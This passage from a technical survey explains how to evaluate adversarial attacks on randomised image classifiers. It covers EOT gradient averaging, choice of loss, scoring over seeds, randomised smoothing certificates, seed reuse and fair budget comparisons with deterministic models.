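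The gap was even larger for an ensemble of three networks whose training made them vulnerable to different perturbations: 43.36% under PGD and 14.88% under ARC. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* later changed ARC to visit the classifiers in random order, so that it does not favour particular ones. ARC needs a list of classifiers, so it does not apply directly to a model with continuous noise, where every seed gives a slightly different classifier.

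### The choice of loss and the variance of the gradient

Sitawarin and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of objectives for models with too many seeds to list. Their defence makes 20 copies of an image, applies 14 random transformations to each, and averages the resulting probabilities. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ε = 16/255. The attacks used 10 sampled copies per step. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

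| Objective | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the cross-entropy losses | 82.34 | 73.36 | 71.70 |
| Cross-entropy of the average probabilities | 82.37 | 71.05 | 65.06 |
| Margin loss of the average logits | 80.67 | 66.11 | 58.26 |

The second objective matches how the defence makes its decision, yet the third was stronger. An objective that is easy to optimise can give a stronger attack than one that matches the defence exactly, and averaging logits avoids the vanishing gradients of very confident probabilities. The number of seeds also affected the objectives differently. At 200 steps, going from 5 to 20 sampled copies lowered accuracy under the margin attack from 70.67% to 62.48%, but slightly raised it, from 74.81% to 76.06%, when the attack maximised the average of the losses.

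Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the ranking to gradient variance. They took the sign of each single-seed gradient and measured how much the signs varied between seeds, on a scale where 1 means they agree no more than random signs would. Of the three objectives, the average of the losses had the highest variance and the margin loss had the lowest. They also claim that the margin loss gives unbiased gradient estimates because it is linear, but this is true only while the same wrong class scores highest in every sample, since the loss contains a maximum over the wrong classes.

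Another of their tests complicates this explanation. They used the same sequence of transformation types for all the copies within a step but let the other random settings vary. The variance fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but accuracy under the average-of-losses attack fell from 70.79% to 51.44%. They describe this as accepting some bias in return for lower variance. But if the attack draws a new sequence at each step, the bias averages out over the attack, and the measured variance leaves out the differences between sequences. The change in measured variance seems too small to explain a 19-point drop in accuracy.

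The test also affects how to read the table, because every attack except the baseline (first row) used a shared sequence. The baseline therefore differs from the other attacks in both its objective and its lack of a shared sequence, so only the second and third rows give a clean comparison of objectives.

Their full attack combined the margin loss with two other changes. One gives less weight to gradients that pass through certain blocks of the network. The other is a form of momentum, in which each step follows a running total of past gradients, so that the attack averages over the seeds of many steps. The full attack lowered accuracy on Imagenette to 6.34%, compared with 70.79% for the baseline. Momentum seems to have contributed most, since it lowered accuracy to 23% alone, while the other two changes together lowered it only to 51%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 33.83% to 29.91%,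 so the large gain on Imagenette may not carry over to other defences.

The standard attack ensemble by Croce and Hein, combined with EOT, did worse than the baseline on both datasets and left accuracy at 85.46% on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest this is because the ensemble's component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may only be due to a lucky seed. The attacker would do better to keep raising the expected loss.

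Attacks from 2026 still rely on these tools. *TARO* uses the plain average over seeds. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* combines EOT over random geometric transformations with momentum. It divides each gradient by its mean absolute value, adds the result to a running total, and takes the sign only of that total. Sitawarin and colleagues instead take the sign of each gradient before adding it. In the earlier example of a pixel with rates of +10 and −1, a running total of the raw single-seed gradients would eventually point up, the correct direction, but a running total of their signs would point down.

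## How are results over many seeds turned into a robustness score?

Once an attack has produced a perturbed input, the evaluator can run the model on it with many new seeds and count the errors. Doing this for every test input gives a list of estimated failure probabilities. Papers usually report a single number, which can be computed from this list in at least four reasonable ways.

### Four scores

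Each score is an average over the test inputs. The table shows what an input with failure probability e adds to that average.

| Score | Contribution of one input | Suitable for a system that |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 1 − e | runs once on each input, with a new seed |
| Share within a limit ρ | 1 if e ≤ ρ, otherwise 0 | has to be reliable on each input separately |
| Vote accuracy | probability that the correct class wins a vote over k seeds | runs k times and returns the most common label |
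| Survival rate | (1 − e)ᴺ | lets an attacker submit the same input N times, with a new seed each time |

For a deterministic model, e is 0 or 1 and all four scores equal ordinary robust accuracy (for any ρ below 1).

Theoretical work usually uses mean accuracy. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) and *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* both measure error under attack by averaging the highest failure probability that an attacker can cause on each input. Mean accuracy under the best possible attack is 1 minus this average. Mean accuracy is the right score for a photo-sorting service that labels each picture once, where only the total number of errors matters.

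A limit on each input's error probability is more suitable when errors on one input can't be offset by good results on others. For example, thousands of cars may photograph the same altered road sign, each with its own seed. If 30% of them misread it, the sign is dangerous however well the model does elsewhere. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) counts an input as a failure only if its error probability exceeds a tolerance ρ. In that paper the perturbation is random rather than the model's seed, but the same rule can be applied directly to seeds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this rule with averaging the error probabilities and with requiring all of them to be zero.

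The choice of ρ is somewhat arbitrary. With a limit of 1%, an input that fails on 1.1% of seeds counts the same as one that always fails. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also objects that such guarantees are hard to read because they combine a probability of error on one input, a probability of meeting an input that exceeds the limit, and a level of statistical confidence. The objection is fair, but a shorter statement would omit a number that readers need.

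A similar but earlier definition, in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019), counts the inputs for which a permitted perturbation can shift the distribution of the model's answers by more than ε. This measures the stability of the answers rather than their correctness, so a model that ignores its input would get a perfect result.

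Mean accuracy, the share within a limit and the survival rate never increase as e increases, so the perturbation with the highest failure probability is the worst for all three. Voting can be an exception, as in the earlier example where the errors were split among three wrong classes.

### How far the scores diverge

The next table compares five imaginary two-class models. The limit is 1%, the vote uses 101 seeds, and the attacker may submit an input 100 times. The survival rates are for each model without voting.

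| Model | Mean accuracy | Within limit | Vote accuracy | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 99% of inputs, always wrong on 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Always right on half the inputs, right 98% of the time on the rest | 99% | 50% | 100% | 57% |
| Right 99% of the time on every input | 99% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Right 60% of the time on every input | 60% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Right 40% of the time on every input | 40% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

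The first three models have the same mean accuracy, but their survival rates range from 99% to 37%. A model with mean accuracy a has a survival rate between aᴺ and a. It is aᴺ if every input has the same failure probability, and a if each input either always fails or never fails. A published mean accuracy is therefore little help in estimating survival over repeated attempts unless the paper also gives the distribution of failure probabilities. Surviving repeated attempts also requires much higher reliability than most papers' figures suggest. For an input to survive 100 attempts with 99% probability, its failure probability per attempt has to be about 0.01% or less.

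The voting column follows from the binomial distribution. With two classes and an odd number of seeds k, the correct class wins with probability

Σ C(k, j) · (1 − e)ʲ · eᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than k/2,

where j is the number of correct votes and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k votes are correct. For k = 101 and e = 0.4, the average number of correct votes is 60.6 and the standard deviation is 4.9. The vote goes wrong only if there are 50 correct votes or fewer, which is about two standard deviations below the average. If e = 0.6, the same calculation works against the model, and a model that was right 40% of the time is now almost always wrong.

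Vote accuracy and survival rate both equal the mean accuracy when k or N is 1. As k grows, the vote accuracy of a two-class model approaches the share of inputs with a failure probability below 1/2 (leaving aside exact ties). As N grows, the survival rate approaches the share of inputs that never fail, which is a much stricter condition.

Mean accuracy sets a lower bound on the accuracy of a majority vote over many seeds. If a model's mean accuracy is 90%, its average failure probability is 10%. At most 20% of inputs can then have a failure probability of 1/2 or more, because 20% × 1/2 is already 10%. A vote over enough seeds will therefore be at least 80% accurate, and may reach 100%.

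### Votes over new seeds and fixed seeds

Whether to score single runs or votes depends on what the operator deploys. *Stochastic Security*, whose defence averages class scores over many runs, however, argues that any fair evaluation of a stochastic defence must use the averaged output, because a single run can go wrong by chance and an evaluator may then credit the attack with an error that the perturbation did not cause. It reports that for many images, the prediction varied when scores were averaged over about 10 runs but was consistently correct with about 150.

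This is a good argument if the system does 150 runs per answer. A system that runs once will make those chance errors in use, so its score should include them. Chance is also hard to remove completely. At each step, the paper's attack averages 15 runs and, if the result is wrong, checks again with 150 new ones. The attack stops as soon as an image fails both checks, so a long attack gives the model many opportunities to fail by bad luck. The paper acknowledges that some of the late successes in its longer attacks probably arose this way.

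*Distributional Adversarial Loss* proves a guarantee for votes over seeds that the operator draws once and keeps. Let δ be a small probability and η a margin below 1/2. If the vote uses enough seeds, then with probability at least 1 − δ over their draw, the share of inputs on which attacks succeed is at most δ plus the share of inputs whose worst failure probability is at least 1/2 − η. This holds even if the attacker knows the seeds.

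The number of seeds required is (100/η²) ln(N/δ), where N is the number of permitted perturbed inputs. For CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so N can be as large as 17³⁰⁷². With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula then gives about 87 million seeds. A standard concentration inequality would reduce this to roughly 440,000, which is still far too many to run.

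The experiment in the same paper used 11 networks, each with its own fixed set of random filters. Their vote was 63.0% accurate under PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 runs with new filters each time. The theorem can't explain that result. Each of the 11 networks had also been trained with its own filters, so the two votes differ in more than their seeds. Both votes were more accurate under AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks by Croce and Hein (67.0% and 65.9%, respectively), although AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD. The attacks were probably poorly adapted to both models, and the true accuracies are probably lower.

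### Randomised smoothing

The best-known voted model is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary classifier f and define a smoothed classifier

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + z) = c ),

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. In effect, g takes a vote over infinitely many seeds, so it is deterministic.

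Voting makes it possible to prove that no small perturbation changes the answer. Suppose that f gives the correct class on a share p of noisy copies of x, with p above 1/2. An attacker then moves x by a distance d in the ℓ2 norm. Cohen and colleagues showed that among all classifiers with the same p, the one that suffers most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, the share of correct copies falls to

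Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For any other classifier, the share stays at least this high. The correct class keeps its majority as long as this number is above 1/2, which is true whenever d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). This distance is the certified radius.

For example, let p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. The certified radius is 0.64, so no perturbation of size 0.5 can change the answer of g. But such a perturbation may reduce the share of correct copies from 90% to 61%. The certificate covers only the vote, so if the operator used a single noisy copy per answer, this input would fail on up to 39% of runs.

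A weaker guarantee exists for single runs. Pinot and colleagues (2021) proved that with the same kind of noise, a perturbation of size d lowers mean accuracy by at most 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, or 38 percentage points in this example. They report CIFAR-10 models with over 82% accuracy on unaltered images and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5.

Nobody can compute g exactly for a neural network. In practice, a program approximates g by classifying n noisy copies of the input and counting the votes, so it is a stochastic model again, with all n noise vectors as its seed. Cohen and colleagues add a statistical test that makes the program abstain if the leading class is not far enough ahead. With probability at least 1 − α, the program either returns the same class as g or abstains. On unattacked ImageNet images, with α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when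 it used 100 copies per image and on 1% when it used 10,000.

An attacker can also try to make the program abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the program will then often abstain even though g is still correct. Whether an evaluator should count an abstention as an error depends on what the system does next. An abstention is harmless in an upload filter that sends doubtful cases to a human moderator, but not in a self-driving car.

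Cohen and colleagues count only correct answers with a large enough certified radius. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of test images against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, using a model with 67% ordinary accuracy. This certified accuracy is a lower bound on the robust accuracy of g, apart from a 0.1% chance of error per image, whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. Certifying one image used about 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds, while an ordinary prediction used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

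### Repeated attempts

A vote over a limited number of new seeds can still be wrong, and an attacker who can resubmit an input has many chances to get a wrong answer. In the earlier example, taking 101 votes raised the chance of a right answer from 60% to 98%. Over 100 independent attempts, the model with voting answers all 100 correctly only about one time in eight. With 401 votes per answer, it would do so more than 99% of the time, but would need four times as much computation.

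Lucas and colleagues measured this effect on randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled the results and divided them into groups of n. They took the most common label in each group as one prediction, so a single set of runs gave 100,000 predictions per image for n = 1 and 1,000 for n = 100. From these they calculated p, the probability of a correct prediction, for each image, then averaged pᴺ over the test set to get the survival rate after N attempts.

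The fixed-seed version of randomised smoothing uses the same n noise vectors on every run, so its accuracy is the same for any N. The accuracy of randomised smoothing kept falling as N grew, eventually dropping below that of the fixed-seed version for every n tested, including the n = 100 used in the original work. The copies came from ordinary test images rather than optimised adversarial examples. An attacker who first looked for a perturbation with a high failure probability would presumably need fewer attempts.

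Lucas and colleagues also offer a short proof that randomness always hurts against a persistent attacker, but the result does not hold for every input. They write q for the probability that the fixed-seed model is correct on an input, and state that pᴺ ≤ q is guaranteed, with strict inequality whenever p is below 1. Once the operator has fixed the seed, however, q is either 0 or 1. Suppose a model classifies an image correctly on 90% of seeds and the operator fixes one of the other 10%. Then q = 0, while the stochastic model classifies the image correctly on both of two attempts with probability 0.9² = 0.81.

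The inequality does hold on average over the choice of the fixed seed. A randomly chosen seed is correct on this image with probability p, so the average of q is p, and pᴺ ≤ p for any N of at least 1. The inequality is strict if N is at least 2 and p lies strictly between 0 and 1. It still holds after averaging over test images, but an operator who fixes one seed gets a single draw rather than the average. If some seeds are bad for most images, an unlucky operator could get a fixed-seed model that does worse than the stochastic model does after several attempts. This probably had little effect on the smoothing experiment, since votes over 100 noise vectors vary little.

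Fixing the seed has other drawbacks. Lucas and colleagues note that smoothing loses its certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise vectors can optimise against them. In their gradient attacks, however, the fixed-seed and random-seed versions were about equally robust once the vote used five or more copies. Fixing the seed also makes errors permanent. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes deterministically altering a classifier's outputs to protect the model, accepts a "persistent error set" in exchange for making repeated queries useless.

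How much this matters depends on whether the attacker needs one particular input to get through. Suppose each of 100 banned pictures has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. If the model uses a new seed for each submission, an attacker who submits one picture 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through at least once. If the seed is fixed, resubmitting a picture gains nothing, but submitting each of the 100 pictures once gives the same 63% chance that at least one gets through, and any picture that does will get through every time.

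## How many seeds are needed, and which may be reused?

With only a few runs per input, any of these scores is a noisy estimate. Extra runs reduce the noise, but they do not correct the bias that arises when an evaluator scores a perturbed input on the same seeds that the attack used to find it.

### The variance of mean accuracy

An evaluator draws n test inputs at random, attacks each one, and runs the model on each perturbed input with m new seeds. Let pₓ be the probability of a correct answer on the perturbed version of input x. The share of correct answers among all nm runs estimates mean accuracy.

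For one input, the m answers behave like m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability pₓ. The share of correct answers therefore has mean pₓ and variance pₓ(1 − pₓ)/m. But the input is also a random draw. By the law of total variance, the share for a randomly drawn input has a variance equal to the variance of its mean plus the mean of its variance:

Var(pₓ) + E[ pₓ(1 − pₓ) ]/m.

Averaging n independent shares of this kind divides the variance by n, which gives

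Var(pₓ)/n + E[ pₓ(1 − pₓ) ]/(nm).

More seeds per input shrink only the second term, while more inputs shrink both. With m = 1, the two terms add up to a(1 − a)/n, where a is the true mean accuracy, however the pₓ are distributed. Testing with one seed per input is therefore as precise as testing a deterministic model with the same accuracy and number of inputs.

The benefit of additional seeds depends on how the errors are distributed. The next table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for 1,000 inputs and a mean accuracy of 50%.

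| Probability of a correct answer | 1 seed | 10 seeds | 100 seeds | Unlimited seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every input | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0% on half the inputs, 100% on the rest | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In the middle row, going from one seed to ten reduces the error as much as adding 1,500 inputs would. Beyond ten, more seeds barely reduce the error, and a standard error of 0.5 points requires at least 3,300 inputs however many seeds are used. If the total number of runs is fixed, it is best to use one seed each on as many inputs as possible, because the second term depends only on the total, nm. In practice, every new input needs its own attack, which usually takes far more compute than a few test runs, so it is worth using several test seeds per input.

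The formula assumes new seeds for every input. Code that resets the random generator before each image, or draws one set of random weights for a whole batch, breaks this assumption. If all inputs share the same m seeds, and the model's overall accuracy has variance v across seeds, the variance of the estimate grows by v(1 − 1/n)/m, and adding inputs can't remove this increase. For example, if accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, an estimate from a single shared seed will have a standard error of about 2 points, even with a million images.

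With separate seeds, the evaluator can calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the n per-input shares by √n. This covers the variation from both inputs and seeds. Researchers more often rerun the same test set a few times and report the standard deviation of the totals, which leaves out the variation from inputs. For example, Croce and Hein's 26.3% robust accuracy on 1,000 images had a standard deviation of 0.85 points over five runs, but its full standard error is about 1.4 points. The smaller figure is correct only if the question is limited to those 1,000 images.

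Mean accuracy is unbiased even with one seed per input, but some other scores are not. If a model answers an input correctly on 90% of seeds, its chance of getting through 100 attempts without an error is about 0.003%. An evaluator who tries ten seeds has a 35% chance of seeing no errors, and would then estimate that chance at 100%. Bounding the failure probability also takes many seeds. An evaluator needs 299 runs without an error to show with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than 1% of seeds for one input.

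### Separate seeds for the attack and the test

Suppose an attack checks its current input on one new seed after each of 20 steps and stops at the first error. If the input at every step fails on 20% of seeds, it will count as broken with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99, although it fails on only 20% of new seeds. Even without a perturbation, an input that fails on 5% of seeds would count as broken with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

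Choosing among finished candidates causes a milder form of the same bias. If ten perturbed versions of an image each have a true failure probability of 20%, and each is run on its own 20 seeds, the version with the most failures will fail on 34% of its seeds on average. Its expected failure rate on new seeds is still 20%.

To get an unbiased score, an evaluator can build and select the perturbed input on attack seeds, then fix the choice before scoring it on test seeds used in neither step. Selecting on the same seeds used to build the candidates favours overfitted ones, which weakens the attack, but the score is still unbiased for the chosen candidate.

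Some reuse is harmless or even useful. All candidates for one input can share the same selection seeds, which usually makes the comparison between them less noisy. The evaluator should also run the unperturbed input on the same test seeds as the perturbed one, and report clean accuracy from those runs. If an input fails on 5% of test seeds without a perturbation and 20% with one, the attack raises the failure rate by 15 percentage points. A second attack can use the same test seeds if the evaluator reports the two attacks separately. Taking the worse of the two results for each input would require new seeds, because it is another selection step.

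Stopping at the first error is appropriate when the attacker submits every candidate to the live system and needs only one success. The result is a survival rate, and the evaluator shouldn't report it as mean accuracy.

### Rules for declaring success

*Stochastic Security* uses a second check on 150 new runs to avoid counting chance errors as successful attacks. Before the attack, it also averages 150 runs on the unaltered image, and if the answer is wrong, it counts the image as an error without attacking it. It uses only 15 runs for each gradient because 150 would take a great deal of computation, and the attack came close to its full strength with 15 to 20 runs per step.

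An image may go through up to 51 checks in each of five restarts. If a borderline image failed both stages by chance once in 1,000 checks, it would have a 23% chance of being declared broken over all 255 checks.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, separate the two stages completely. They save the perturbed image when the attack ends and score it in an independent validation step. They warn that counting the first state that breaks the model can overstate the attack's success. The earlier paper on *DiffAttack*, an attack on diffusion-based purification, reported robust accuracies of 46.88% and 54.69% for two purifiers. When Du and colleagues evaluated *DiffAttack* with their own validation step, the accuracies were 55.49% and 64.70% on single runs. They also fixed problems in existing implementations, and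 the clean accuracies differ from those in the original paper, so the rule for counting successes may not explain the whole gap.

*DiffAttack* (2023) points out that one misclassification doesn't show that an example fails often. Accepting an example after one misclassification can also make an attack look too weak, as happened with AutoAttack. AutoAttack keeps either the original image or the result of one of its attacks as the final example. According to Liu and colleagues, its version for randomised models accepted an example after a single wrong answer, so a weak example, or even an unaltered image, could replace a strong one. When the evaluator runs the model again on the accepted example, the answer is often correct, and the model looks more robust than it is.

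Liu and colleagues proposed running the model 20 times on each candidate and keeping the candidate with the lowest accuracy. The table shows their robust accuracy results, in per cent, for three diffusion-based purifiers on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm. The last column is for PGD with 20 steps and 10 seeds per step.

| Purifier | Original AutoAttack | Modified AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
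| DiffPure | 62.11 | 56.25 | 55.96 |
| DDPM-based | 57.81 | 46.88 | 48.63 |
| DDIM-based | 50.20 | 40.62 | 44.73 |

Under the ℓ2 norm, the change lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 6.5 points. These are large differences for a change in how the program picks its examples, and they explain how an ensemble could do worse than plain PGD. The proposal still requires separate test seeds, because the lowest of several 20-run accuracies is biased downwards, as in the example with ten candidates.

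Some papers, such as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, still use AutoAttack's version for randomised models. Robust accuracy measured this way is hard to interpret unless the paper states how many runs were used to decide whether to keep each example.

### Customary numbers of seeds

Papers report seed counts for both the attack and the prediction, and the two are easy to confuse. For the attack, the count usually means seeds per step. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found that one is often enough. They used one seed per step to attack four randomised defences that earlier work had broken with 10 to 40, and still succeeded on between 96.1% and 100% of images. They broke the resize-and-pad defence in 200 steps with one seed each, while the earlier attack had used 1,000 steps with 30 seeds each.

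Their explanation is that an attack with many small steps already averages over seeds. Using several seeds within a step helps only if the defence is random enough. The number of runs also matters for attacks without gradients, because they compare the model's scores before and after each change, and noise in a single run can make that comparison wrong. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) applies Square Attack to a defence that randomises the scores, with 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 runs per query.

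For each prediction, Gao and colleagues list one run for defences with little randomness, 30 for random cropping, and 500 or more for defences with a larger range of random choices. They use 500 in their main experiments. The model combines these runs into one answer, usually by majority vote. The m in the variance formula counts these combined answers, not the individual runs. If a vote over 500 runs is rarely close, one answer per input is enough.

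### How the two counts affect the attack

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analyse models that average their outputs over several seeds before choosing a class. The attacker builds the perturbation δ on an average over A seeds, and the model then makes its prediction with an average over B new ones. Their main quantity is the distance from the original input to the decision boundary, measured in the direction of the attack:

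distance = M / ( ‖g‖ · cos α ).

M is the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong class on the prediction seeds. The vector g points in the direction in which M falls fastest, its length ‖g‖ is the rate of that fall, and α is the angle between g and δ. For a linear classifier, the perturbation reduces M by ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos α. The attack therefore fails exactly when the distance is greater than ‖δ‖ for every wrong class. (If cos α is zero or negative, the attack never reaches the boundary and the distance counts as infinite.)

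With M = 2, ‖g‖ = 1 and a perturbation of size 2.5, an attack in the right direction succeeds because the boundary is 2 away. If the cosine of the angle between the attack and the right direction is 0.6, the boundary is 3.3 away in the attack's direction and the attack fails.

More attack seeds make the direction less noisy and so reduce the angle. Däubener and Fischer give no formula for the expected angle, but a rough one is easy to derive for a one-step attack on a linear model with many inputs. Let μ be the average single-seed gradient of the loss, and let τ be the total variance of the gradient's entries divided by ‖μ‖². If the noise is spread over many directions, it is nearly at right angles to μ, which gives

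- ‖g‖ ≈ ‖μ‖ · √(1 + τ/B);
- cos α ≈ 1 / √( (1 + τ/A)(1 + τ/B) ).

In the product ‖g‖ · cos α, the terms with B cancel, leaving ‖μ‖ / √(1 + τ/A). The average effect of the attack therefore depends on the number of attack seeds but not on the number of prediction seeds. For τ = 10, an attack with 1, 5, 10 or 100 seeds achieves about 30%, 58%, 71% or 95% of the largest possible average reduction in M. An attack with many steps needs fewer seeds per step.

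Däubener and Fischer prove the independence from B without this approximation. They also argue that the attacker can never fully overcome the randomness, because the angle stays above zero even with unlimited attack seeds. But the noise that widens the angle also makes g longer, so in the linear case the average reduction in M is still as large as for a deterministic model with the fully averaged output. The remaining angle shows what the attacker could gain by learning the prediction seeds.

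Their experiments used small networks on images of clothing and larger ones on CIFAR-10. More attack seeds lowered accuracy in every model they tested, and the effect also appeared with 100-step PGD. With 100 attack seeds, they then raised the number of prediction seeds from 1 to 100. Accuracy under attack barely changed for two CIFAR-10 networks, from 42.64% to 42.82% and from 47.18% to 47.02%. For one of the clothing networks it rose from 44.67% to 47.96%, more than the variation between repeated runs (standard deviations of 1.19 and 0.24 points) would readily explain.

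Du and colleagues found larger changes for diffusion-based purification. Averaging over 50 runs instead of one lowered accuracy under their own attack from 45.69% to 42.75% for one purifier and from 40.20% to 35.29% for another. Under the weaker DiffAttack, it raised the first purifier's accuracy from 55.49% to 61.57%.

The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the average reduction in M, whereas accuracy depends on how often M falls below zero. Averaging over more prediction seeds has much the same effect as voting. It tends to lower measured accuracy after a strong attack, which leaves many inputs that the model gets wrong on more than half of seeds, and to raise it after a weak one.

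## How can a stochastic model be compared fairly with a deterministic one?

Papers on stochastic models usually report the models' robust accuracy next to figures for deterministic models. If the attack on the stochastic model was weaker, the comparison will show an advantage that doesn't exist. A fair comparison uses the same perturbation set, test inputs, model access and gradient budget for both attacks, with a loss suited to each model. It also allows both models the same amount of computation per answer.

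### Perturbations, access and loss

It is simple to test both models on the same images with the same norm and ε, but harder to give the attacker equal access to both. If the attacker has exact gradients for one model but only approximations for the other, the comparison partly measures the quality of the approximation. In the BaRT experiment described earlier, the approximation alone accounted for a 39-point difference in accuracy. A hidden-seed attacker should know everything about both models except the seed.

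Using the same loss on both models can be unfair, because a loss that works well on a deterministic model can give very noisy gradients on a stochastic one. It is safer to try the same list of losses on both and keep the one that gives the strongest attack on each.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a stochastic model under 100-step PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, with five restarts and five seeds per step. The best deterministic model in the RobustBench documentation by Croce and colleagues has 73.71% at ε = 8/255. These figures would not show that the stochastic model is more robust even if both used the same ε, because the 73.71% comes from AutoAttack's four standard attacks and the 76.10% from a single type of attack that the model's designers ran themselves.

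The stochastic model's accuracy was also still falling as the number of attack steps rose to 100. The paper cites this as evidence that the gradients are informative, which is reasonable, but the continuing fall also suggests that a longer attack would lower the accuracy further. As a second check, the paper reports that the model was more accurate under the gradient-free Square Attack (81.81%) than under AutoAttack's version for randomised models (76.63%). The opposite result would have been a common warning sign of faulty gradients. But randomness weakens both kinds of attack, as Croce and colleagues point out, so a stochastic model can pass this check even if its gradients are poor.

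### The gradient budget

Suppose an attack on a stochastic model takes 100 steps with 20 seeds per step. It uses 2,000 gradient evaluations per image. Running the same program with the same settings on a deterministic model looks like equal treatment, but the seed has no effect there, so all 20 gradients in a step are identical:

(1/20) · [ ∇L(x′) + … + ∇L(x′) ] = ∇L(x′).

EOT then reduces to ordinary PGD, and 19 of every 20 gradients are wasted. The deterministic model has faced only a 100-step attack.

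To match the budget, the evaluator should attack the deterministic model with 2,000 useful gradients per image, either in one run of 2,000 steps or in 20 restarts of 100 steps. The stronger option depends on the model, so the evaluator should ideally try both and keep the stronger result. Running both in full would take 4,000 gradients, so the evaluator should halve each one or choose between them on separate images.

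An attack on a stochastic model uses compute for gradients, but it may also use compute to run the model many times without computing a gradient, for example to choose between finished candidates. *AttackBench* (2024), a framework for comparing attacks, gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. It argues that new attacks often appear to beat older ones because their designers used different settings and numbers of passes.

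### More steps or more seeds

The attack on the stochastic model also has to use its budget well. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* measures an attack's strength by the total number of gradients it computes, which is the number of steps times the number of seeds per step. The table shows the success rates of attacks with and without EOT that used the same total.

| Defence and attacker's aim | Gradients per image | With EOT | One seed per step |
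|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation, any wrong label | 50 | 100% (10 steps × 5 seeds) | 100% |
| Random rotation, one chosen label | 50 | 99.0% (10 × 5) | 99.0% |
| Detector that tests images with random noise | 4,000 | 100% (100 × 40) | 96.1% |
| Randomised smoothing, one chosen label | 1,000 | 40.3% (100 × 10) | 34.8% |

Averaging over seeds made no difference to attacks on the rotation defence, which turned each ImageNet image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. It did help against randomised smoothing with a noise level of 0.5, where the gradients vary more between seeds. At a noise level of 0.25, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for more steps.

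The step size affects these comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that attacks with one seed per step worked best with small steps, while EOT needed larger ones. They suggest that an averaged gradient is reliable enough to justify a larger step. Using one step size for both attacks will therefore favour one of them. In the smoothing experiment, Gao and colleagues tried several step sizes for each attack and reported the best result. They did no further tuning for the detector, so the 3.9-point gap may overstate the benefit of EOT.

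One of the defences attacked was a deterministic network with a discontinuous activation function, which makes its gradients erratic. An earlier attack on it added random noise to the input and averaged the gradients over about 1,000 noisy copies per step. The attacker adds this noise, so this differs from averaging over a model's own seed. Such smoothing can help against a deterministic model, but even here an attack using 40,000 steps with one gradient each succeeded on 98.4% of images, compared with 100% for an attack using 100,000 gradients.

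The total budget also matters when interpreting the *DRIFT* result mentioned earlier, where going from 5 to 20 seeds per step lowered robust accuracy by about 19 points. The number of steps stayed the same, so the 20-seed attack used four times as many gradients. The result shows that the 5-seed attack was too weak, but not that extra seeds are a better use of gradients than extra steps. Testing that would require comparing the 20-seed attack with a 5-seed attack that takes four times as many steps.

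Two attacks that compute the same number of gradients can take different amounts of time. If the hardware has enough memory, it can compute all 20 gradients of a step at once, so 100 steps with 20 seeds will finish much sooner than 2,000 steps with one. Gao and colleagues still prefer the total count, because an evaluator whose hardware has no spare memory has to compute the gradients one batch after another.

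### When equal budgets are not enough

With equal budgets, one attack may reach full strength while the other is still improving. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, ten steps of PGD usually bring a deterministic model close to its lowest accuracy, but their best attack on random transformations needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off. With 10 samples per step, a budget of 2,000 gradients would allow only 200 steps.

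At that budget, the stochastic model scores higher because it is slow to attack. That slowness may matter against an attacker with little computing power, but it doesn't show that perturbations that cause errors are rare. Gao and colleagues note that real attackers with full access have good reason to continue until the attack converges, however much computation that takes. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy at several budgets, raising the budget until accuracy levels off for both models. The equal-budget results show how much the randomness slows the attack, but the accuracy at which each model levels off is a better estimate of its robustness.

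### Computation per answer

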